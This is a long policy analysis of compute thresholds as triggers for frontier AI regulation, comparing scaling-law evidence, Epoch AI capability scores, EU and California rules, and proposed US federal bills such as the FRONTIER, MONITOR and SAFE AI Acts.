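The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model's errors fall as its developer adds compute. Researchers usually measure these errors as loss, which is higher when a model predicts unfamiliar text badly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that using ten times as much compute cut a language model's loss by about 11 percent, and that the pattern held over many orders of magnitude.

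Lower loss usually means better skills, but particular skills emerge less predictably, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, then scores jumped well above chance when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. That may be true, but nearly correct code is also no use to an attacker who needs it to work.

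Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI publishes the scores next to its estimates of training compute. These are some of them, in order of release:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
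| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Scores track release date more closely than training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 16 points higher. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with an eighth of its compute. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 of its compute. The margin of error runs from roughly 4 points below each score to 7 above, so a gap of one or two points means little. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4, which is well outside that margin, yet the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would cover a model like GPT-4 and miss Kimi K2.5.

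Compute is also a poor predictor of which of several similar models is best. Epoch AI lists eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) released between May 2025 and January 2026 and trained with between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Their scores range from 141 to 148, a 7-point spread that is nearly as wide as the average 8-point gap in 2026 between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones.

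This evidence is consistent with the scaling laws, since a developer that keeps its methods fixed and uses more compute still gets a better model. But a legal threshold has to work across different developers and different years, where compute alone predicts capability much less well. It predicts best when the differences in compute are very large. Epoch AI still calls compute a useful proxy for capability, and nobody expects a language model trained with 10^21 operations to compete with any model in the table.

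### From general ability to dangerous ability

Many dangerous skills are ordinary skills used to cause harm. For example, a model that can find and repair a fault in a program has most of the skills it needs to exploit one.

In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had written working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model found the faults by working backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. Its makers presumably wanted a model that was good at programming, and such a model can also write attacks like these.

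There is similar evidence in biology. In April 2025, researchers at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 44 percent. Answering questions about a laboratory is easier than working in one, so the test doesn't show that o3 could help a novice make a weapon.

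A month later Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch AI's index. In July 2025 Alibaba released an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, that scores 146 and took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the EU's threshold. Qwen3-235B may still have been less dangerous than Opus 4, because a general score includes a lot of mathematics and programming, and a developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data.

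A model can be more or less dangerous than its general ability suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was close to the best closed models on many general tests. According to a summary of its technical report, *Kimi K3*, it found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. But it failed to produce a working attack in 75 percent of tests of taking over an operating system's kernel, the system's most protected part. It got stuck in unproductive debugging or submitted its work without checking it. A regulator who knew only the model's general score would probably have overestimated its ability to carry out such attacks.

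A model can also be good at a hazardous task without having much general ability. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in February 2025, generates DNA sequences but can't hold a conversation. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and Arc had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Still, an index of general ability would not include a model like this.

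### Hooker's critique and the veto

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker concludes that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and doesn't always run in the same direction. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker's objection that thresholds ignore many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute.

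Epoch AI's scores since then support Hooker's point about instability. They also show GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4, even though speculative estimates put GPT-5's training compute at about an eighth of Grok 4's.

Heim and Koessler think the only purpose of thresholds is to pick out models for closer examination, and that Hooker misjudges this purpose. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose serious risks, and would leave part of that problem to other laws.

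When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. He wanted the debate to be about a system's actual risks, whatever it cost to train.

Newsom's warning is partly right. Evo 2 is the kind of model he described, and its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, far below the bill's threshold. But his alternative is expensive. As Transformer argues, a regulator who ignores compute has to test every new model for dangerous abilities, which means thousands of tests on models that almost certainly don't have them. Large companies could afford this much more easily than start-ups. For biology, a separate, lower threshold would cost less. Executive Order 14110 had one at 10^23 operations, which would have covered Evo 2, but Trump revoked the order a month before the model came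 out.

### Better algorithms and reinforcement learning

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates, based on older models, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the new model's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier, which is also a doubling about every nine months. This is the company's estimate of its own progress, so it may be generous.

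A shortage of compute may have helped Moonshot improve its methods. Its president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). When K3 appeared, The Decoder reported on a Google DeepMind employee's argument that US export controls and the industry's huge spending on data centers both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. K3 is weak evidence against that assumption, because Moonshot also built a much larger model. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for K2, and would take more than three times as much compute to train on the same amount of text.

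Reinforcement learning creates a different problem. The state laws and the EU count the compute it uses, but they count every operation equally, even though some improve a model far more than others. In 2025, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10 percent of the original compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. The researchers estimate that the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training.

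A developer that has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore add 10 percent more compute, improve the model greatly and still be below the states' threshold. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero made a similar gain using about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Its score on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent.

Reasoning training may not keep producing large gains in capability from little compute. In 2025 developers were increasing the compute they used for it about tenfold every three to five months. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, it will add a great deal to the total that the law counts, and models that rely on it will cross the threshold more often. The threshold would become a worse guide to capability only if reinforcement learning stayed as productive at that scale as it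 was at the start.

Tools can improve a model without any further training. The same writers point out that Anthropic's Claude Code makes an ordinary Claude model a much better programmer by giving it access to files, databases and other software. Two companies could therefore use the same model, with the same training compute, and end up with systems of very different ability.

### Whether a filter only has to find the frontier

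Transformer defends compute thresholds as a way to catch abilities no model has yet, such as real help with a biological weapon. Those abilities will probably appear first in the most advanced models, which have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Regulators can test each new generation above the threshold and, if they find nothing dangerous, leave the smaller models alone. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, who list many faults in compute thresholds, also expect new abilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute.

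This reply works only if the leading model is above the threshold when it is released. That has probably been true of the 10^25 threshold since GPT-4, but it is doubtful for 10^26. GPT-5 took the lead on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If the state laws had been in force then, GPT-5 might not have counted as a frontier model. In that case, OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, so it would have had to report serious incidents, but not to produce a transparency report for GPT-5.

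The reply also assumes that it is enough for a trigger to cover the leading developer. Whether it is depends on how soon other developers can reach the same ability with less compute, and on what everyone does in the meantime.

### How soon an ability appears below the threshold

If algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, the delay is easy to calculate:

Delay in months = 9 × log2(compute of the first model ÷ threshold)

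The training compute needed for an ability that first appears at 2 × 10^26 operations would fall to 10^26 after nine months. For an ability that first appears at 10^27, the fall to 10^26 would take about 30 months.

Actual delays have been much shorter. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute and came out 93 days later. At this rate, that should have taken 27 months. GPT-5 used less compute than the states' threshold and matched Grok 4 after 29 days. Kimi K2.5 used less than the EU's threshold and matched Grok 4 in under seven months, which should have taken nearly five years.

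There are several likely reasons. The developers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 may have used more compute than they needed. Later developers could use reinforcement learning and distillation, neither of which the nine-month estimate was designed to measure. They also knew that the ability was possible, which helps developers avoid many failed experiments. Benchmark scores can also overstate the ability of a later developer's model if it was trained specifically for well-known tests.

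Another way to estimate the delay is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek's original R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

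Other measurements give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI's index puts the average for 2026 at four months.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated before Kimi K3 came out that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier.

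The private benchmarks deserve the most weight, since a developer can't train for them. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, which would make all these gaps longer.

An open-weight model can exceed a compute threshold, and Kimi K3 may be above the EU's. Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train K3, and NVIDIA lists the size of the training data as "undisclosed", but the *Kimi K3* model card gives 104 billion active parameters. At that size, training passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens and the states' threshold of 10^26 at about 160 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for K3's predecessor, reports 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 used even slightly more text than K2, or had a substantial amount of reinforcement learning, it is above the EU's threshold.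 To pass the states' threshold in pre-training, it would have needed ten times as much text as K2.

So the best open-weight model in the world is probably in the EU's top tier but probably not a frontier model in California. General abilities first reached above 10^26 operations probably become available below that threshold within three to ten months. The most recent clear case below 10^25 is Kimi K2.5, which came out just under six months after the first model known to beat its score. That delay may have grown since, if Moonshot needed more than 10^25 operations to keep up.

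*The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that such a delay is valuable in itself, because people can prepare defenses while only a few careful companies have a new ability. Three to ten months is long enough to repair a browser, but not to replace a hospital's old computers or for most legislatures to pass a law. If the follower publishes its model's weights, nobody can take them back.

### Six cases under four triggers

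The triggers are easier to compare on the same real cases. DeepSeek built R1 on its general model, V3. SemiAnalysis found that V3 nearly equaled GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5 on a combined score. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with further post-training, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Evo 2 represents biological design models, Claude Mythos Preview closed models with restricted access, and Colossus 1 large data centers that train no AI.

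"Unconfirmed" marks a figure for which there may be estimates, but nothing firm enough to rely on.

| Case | Training compute | Site power | Company's revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 3 MW | Unconfirmed | Uncountable |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Uncountable |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unknown; probably 10^25 to 10^26 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Uncountable |
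| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | About 3 MW | Unconfirmed | Uncountable |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unconfirmed | Over $500 million | A restricted group |
| Colossus 1 | None at present | 340 MW | Over $500 million | Does not apply |

Both power figures for models are the number of chips, about 2,000 in each case, multiplied by 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Nobody can count the users of the first four models because anyone can download the weights.

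The next table applies each trigger separately, although the state laws combine two of them. The thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, 50 megawatts, $500 million a year and 45 million monthly users. The verdicts depend on whether a case deserves testing for catastrophic capability. In a correct pass, the case doesn't deserve testing and the trigger doesn't cover it.

| Case | Compute | Power | Revenue | Users |
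|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Correct pass | Correct pass | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Arguable miss | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probable hit at 10^25, probable miss at 10^26 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Evo 2 | Miss | Miss | Unclear | Miss |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probable hit | Unclear | Hit | Miss |
| Colossus 1 | Correct pass | False alarm | Does not apply | Does not apply |

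Some of these verdicts are debatable. R1 is a miss only if the EU was right to cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the same general score. Someone who thinks neither model could have contributed to a catastrophe would call R1 a correct pass and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a false alarm. Evo 2 is a miss if a model that can write working viral genomes should be tested regardless of what its developer left out of the training data.

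**Compute** tracks catastrophic capability best because it is most directly tied to training a model. Training a strong general model takes a lot of compute, so a very low total is good evidence that a model isn't at the frontier. A high total is weaker evidence of danger, and it is getting weaker. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Most of those will probably be well behind the leading models by then.

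**Power** is a less direct measure of capability than training compute. It measures the capacity to make models or to run many copies of them. A site as large as Colossus 1, if filled with H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so an inspector would have good reason to ask what it was being used for. Colossus 1 trains nothing at present, but it still matters to safety, because a model that can break into computer networks does more damage in 100,000 copies than in one. But a power trigger would treat it the same as a large cryptocurrency mine, whose specialized chips can't train an AI model. DeepSeek, meanwhile, trained V3 with about a seventeenth of the power that Florida counts as a large load.

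**Revenue** measures a company's ability to bear obligations. A revenue trigger covers Mythos because Anthropic sells other models, and it would cover Anthropic even if Mythos were harmless. Without a second test, it would also cover every large supermarket chain and miss laboratories with investor funding but few sales. The company behind K3 had roughly 300 employees when it released the model, according to The Decoder. A small staff is a reasonable ground for lighter paperwork, but it doesn't indicate what the model can do.

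**User numbers** measure exposure, and they can mislead even about that. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot's servers therefore limited its user count. Ten days after the unveiling, it was due to publish the weights, which would let other companies offer K3 to their own customers. From then on, K3 could gain users without Moonshot gaining any.

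## Combining triggers, testing capability and updating the numbers

A law can use more than one trigger. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue conditions, whereas in the EU either compute or the European Commission's own judgment is enough.

### Requiring both or allowing either

In the earlier example, four of twenty models were capable of catastrophe, and a compute threshold covered five models, three of them dangerous. Suppose the law now covers a model only if its developer also has at least $500 million in revenue, and two of the five models come from start-ups below that level, one dangerous and one harmless. The law then covers three models. It has one false alarm instead of two, but it misses two dangerous models instead of one.

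If the law drops the revenue condition and lets a regulator add models by name, the regulator might add the fourth dangerous model and, by mistake, a harmless one. The law would then cover all four dangerous models and three harmless ones.

Requiring two triggers together can only shrink the group that a law covers, and accepting either one can only enlarge it. Adding a second requirement targets dangerous models better only if they are more likely to meet it than harmless ones. Suppose 100 models pass a compute threshold and 30 of them are dangerous. If 60 percent of the dangerous models and 60 percent of the harmless ones come from developers with enough revenue, adding a revenue requirement leaves 18 dangerous models and 42 harmless ones. The law then covers fewer models, but the dangerous share is still 30 percent.

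Revenue may have a weak link of this kind, since rich companies can afford to train the strongest models. But the states chose it to find developers that can afford compliance, and they kept some lighter duties for every developer above the compute threshold. Those duties limit the damage when the revenue condition excludes a dangerous model.

Of the EU's two routes, the compute presumption applies automatically unless the developer rebuts it, while designation works only if somebody notices the model and the Commission decides to act. If the Commission has too few staff to look for models to designate, this second route adds very little.

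Separate laws also combine in this way. A company that offers a model in both California and the EU has duties if either law covers it, so a company that doesn't meet one law's trigger may still meet the other's.

### Five invented developers

The table applies the rules to five invented developers. Each offers its model in California and the EU and uses H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation. The last column adds a hypothetical law that applies to any single site above 50 megawatts.

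| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Power | California | EU | 50 MW law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | One 300 MW site | All duties | Top tier | Covers the site |
| Start-up | 3 × 10^26 | None | One rented 100 MW site | Lighter duties | Top tier | Covers the landlord's site |
| Open-weight developer | 3 × 10^25 | $100 million | One 40 MW site | No duties | Top tier | Misses it |
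| Modifier | Adds 2 × 10^25 to another company's 9 × 10^25 | $800 million | One 20 MW site | Probably no duties | Not a provider | Misses it |
| Distributed developer | 2 × 10^26 | $700 million | Four 20 MW sites | All duties | Top tier | Misses it |

All three approaches cover the established laboratory, which would be hard to miss under any plausible law.

The start-up trains its model in about four months. Because it has no revenue, it needs no safety framework in California and faces no civil penalty under the act, but in the EU all the top-tier duties apply to it.

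The open-weight developer falls between the two compute thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten. Its low revenue makes no difference in California because it doesn't reach the compute threshold there. The EU exempts openly released models from some of the lower tier's paperwork, unless they are in the top tier.

**The modifier** comes closest to having no obligations. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it would be a frontier model under California's law. But the modifier used only 2 × 10^25 of those operations, so it is probably not a frontier developer. In the EU it would become a provider only if it used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original model's compute. The original developer has top-tier duties for the original model, but it is not clear that they extend to the modifier's changes. If the modifier had removed the model's refusals to discuss nerve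 agents, the most direct remedy would be for the Commission to designate the new version.

The distributed developer has 80 megawatts in total and needs about 101 days, if the connections between its sites don't slow it down. Both compute laws cover the developer, but a 50-megawatt law would cover it only if the law added up each user's power across sites.

The 50-megawatt law covers none of the five that California's compute threshold misses. Adding the power test as an alternative would therefore bring in no new developer from this group, though it would bring in some cryptocurrency mines. Requiring developers to meet both tests would be worse, because the distributed developer would no longer be covered. The power test would help mainly with timing, since an inspector could ask the start-up's landlord about the tenant before training began.

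### Testing the model

A test of what the model can do would be the most informative second condition. A law could use compute to select models for testing and reserve its heaviest duties for models that turned out to be dangerous. As written, the EU AI Act partly works this way, since it treats compute as evidence of a model's capabilities.

The main difficulty is that a model has to exist before anyone can test it. The start-up's model would be in training for four months, during which somebody could steal it. A developer can get some earlier warning by testing the partly trained versions it saves at intervals anyway. But the law would need another trigger to determine which developers had to run these tests.

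A test that finds no dangerous ability is also weaker evidence than one that finds it. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given too little time or the wrong tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a trigger based on dangerous abilities gives a developer a reason not to look for them. A law can address this by having someone other than the developer run the tests, but it then needs to specify which developers to test.

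The other argument for a proxy is that testing every model would take too long. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations. If one team needed a month to test each model properly, testing them all would take almost 17 years. Testing only the 30 or so above 10^25 would take two and a half. Like Heim and Koessler, Kumar and Manning see compute as an initial filter. However, the filter's mistakes carry over to later steps. If it leaves out Evo 2, for example, even a perfect biology test won't help, because nobody will run it on that model.

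OpenAI's leaders have suggested a measure that falls somewhere between compute and tests of dangerous abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman calling for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two want laboratories to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as the measure.

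Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. It is another way of writing the loss that appears in scaling laws:

Perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. If ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, to 1.78, perplexity falls to 5.9.

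A developer can calculate perplexity throughout training, so it is available much earlier than the results of most capability tests. It also reflects better algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train a stronger model with the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls while its compute total stays the same. To compare companies, a regulator would have to convert the scores to a common unit, because models divide text into tokens differently, and use test text that is new to every model.

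Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied on December 4. Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws relate compute to the same kind of prediction error. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

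The first and last of these objections are related. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity limit might not have detected any of the improvement that reasoning training gave OpenAI's o1. Laboratories that had reached the limit would therefore have a strong incentive to put their compute into that kind of training. Developers could also game the limit, since a bad score is easier to produce than a good one. Training a model to hold conversations already tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary web pages. These objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger, though regulators could still use it as a warning that an underlying model had become much stronger.

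### The federal bills

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would have to check both the federal and state definitions.

**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced this bill in July 2026. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) calls it a "risk-based framework", but its coverage depends entirely on size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

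- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The money totals include affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months. Each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it did so. For a very large developer, a licensed verification organization also judges whether the framework is good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk.

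The upper tiers require three conditions at once, so the start-up in the table could spend $5 billion on AI and remain in the lowest tier as long as it sold nothing. A rule that accepted either revenue or spending would put it in the large tier. The spending condition mostly protects companies with high revenue but low spending. MiniMax took in enough in nine months of 2025 to meet the large tier's revenue condition, but at the rate it was then spending on research, it would spend only about $720 million in 36 months.

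The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* dates to seven weeks earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that even the draft's basic tier applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would not have covered the start-up.

The bill handles fast growth better than the state laws because it recalculates the 36-month totals on the first day of every month. In the earlier example, the laboratory that released its first model in March 2027 did not count as large under the state laws until the following January. With revenue of $70 million a month, it would pass the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold in March and count as large on April 1 if it had already spent $1 billion. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, if the act had been law for at least a year.

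The drafting has some problems. AI spending includes money for security and evaluation, so a developer at $990 million could cross the threshold by spending another $15 million on safety tests. That probably wouldn't stop anyone from testing, but legislators could easily leave safety work out of the total. The definition of an affiliate is a bigger problem. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary" but, almost certainly by mistake, doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, the definition would include a parent that owned its AI laboratory through a holding company but not one that owned it directly.

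The bill also leaves unclear whether the modifier is a frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification. That quantity could be the modifier's own 2 × 10^25 operations or the finished model's 1.1 × 10^26.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

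Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. Schiff's December 3 announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". A vague definition does more harm in a licensing law than in a reporting law. A developer that wrongly thinks it is covered files an unnecessary form under a reporting law, but may delay a harmless product for months under a licensing law.

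Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the **SAFE AI Act**. Their earlier outline would cover "frontier labs", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which gives no compute or revenue figure. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. It could therefore cover the strong models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released.

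The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how quickly capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Those inputs presumably include training compute, which now determines who must file a report. If training compute also became subject to a legal limit, companies would have a much stronger reason to understate it.

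The White House has set requirements without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given "frontier developers" until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe MONITOR's approval requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

Which developers the auditor deadline covers depends on what "frontier developer" means. If the term means what it does in the state laws, the deadline covers the established laboratory, the start-up and the distributed developer, but not the open-weight developer. This would be stricter than Illinois, which requires audits only above $500 million in revenue and only from 2028. If the White House means the handful of companies that people usually call frontier developers, the deadline might not cover the start-up.

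### Changing the numbers

Most people who study compute thresholds agree that the numbers will need to change, but there are good arguments for both lowering and raising them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a threshold meant to cover a certain level of ability should fall. But the largest training runs keep growing, so a threshold meant to cover only the leaders should rise.

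Before changing the threshold, a legislature has to decide whether it wants to catch every model with a given ability or only the newest ones, because the two aims soon lead to very different numbers. If algorithms halve the compute needed for an ability every nine months, a threshold of 10^26 should fall to about 6 × 10^24 after three years to keep catching models with that ability. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold should rise to about 6 × 10^27 to catch only the newest models, which is about a thousand times the first figure.

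| Threshold | Who can change it | Direction | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 operations | European Commission, by delegated act | Either | After the EU's Parliament and Council have had time to object, normally three months |
| California, 10^26 operations and $500 million | The legislature | Either | Usually the January after a bill passes |
| FRONTIER Act, all thresholds (July text) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | 180 days after the final regulation |

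The EU's method is the most flexible, although the Commission has not used it yet. The Commission can act even faster on a single model by designating it, because this doesn't require changing the threshold for everyone else.

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by January 2027, but they don't bind the legislature. If the legislature accepted one during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. The amendments that removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). That fivefold increase came from a few months of bargaining, and an annual review is unlikely to change the threshold as much.

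Early choices may therefore last. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, counts the question of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come".

The FRONTIER Act's method is the oddest. At least every two years, the under secretary must review the thresholds and publish the result with reasons. The aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The under secretary must also consider advances in algorithms, but better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, and the July text allows only increases. If a review found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could now help someone build a biological weapon, the under secretary could publish that finding but could not extend the law to those models.

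An increase-only rule gives companies some certainty, since no official could suddenly bring a small developer under the act by lowering a threshold. It also makes sense for the revenue threshold, which inflation slowly lowers in real terms. For compute, it makes sense only if over-inclusion is the only error that will grow.

All these methods are slow compared with the technology. An ability that first appears above 10^26 operations probably becomes available below that threshold within three to ten months. California would need about a year to respond, and the FRONTIER Act's regulator could not respond at all. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although its sponsors say it is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The bill's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately, so it should matter more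 in the meantime.

### How many models a fixed line will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning made their forecast in April 2025, considering both the EU's threshold and an American export rule that used 10^26 operations to decide which models to control. The Trump administration dropped the export rule in May.

The forecast starts with the AI industry's total compute use, which it projects to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

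The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
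| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models passing the EU's threshold each year also rises, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028 in the median forecast. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could respond by hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models, or by removing some models from the rules.

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, its intervals included every actual count. This was a mild test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The end of 2024 was a somewhat better test, with the method estimating 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI finding 24, though Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of that year's largest model.

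The forecast is hard to check because later counts conflict. Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025, but CSIS's figures for May 2026, which also come from Epoch AI, add up to about eighteen. A running total can't fall, so either Epoch AI withdrew some of its estimates or CSIS used a stricter list. Thirty is probably closer to the truth, and it was already near the bottom of the forecast's range for the end of 2025, more than eight months before that date.

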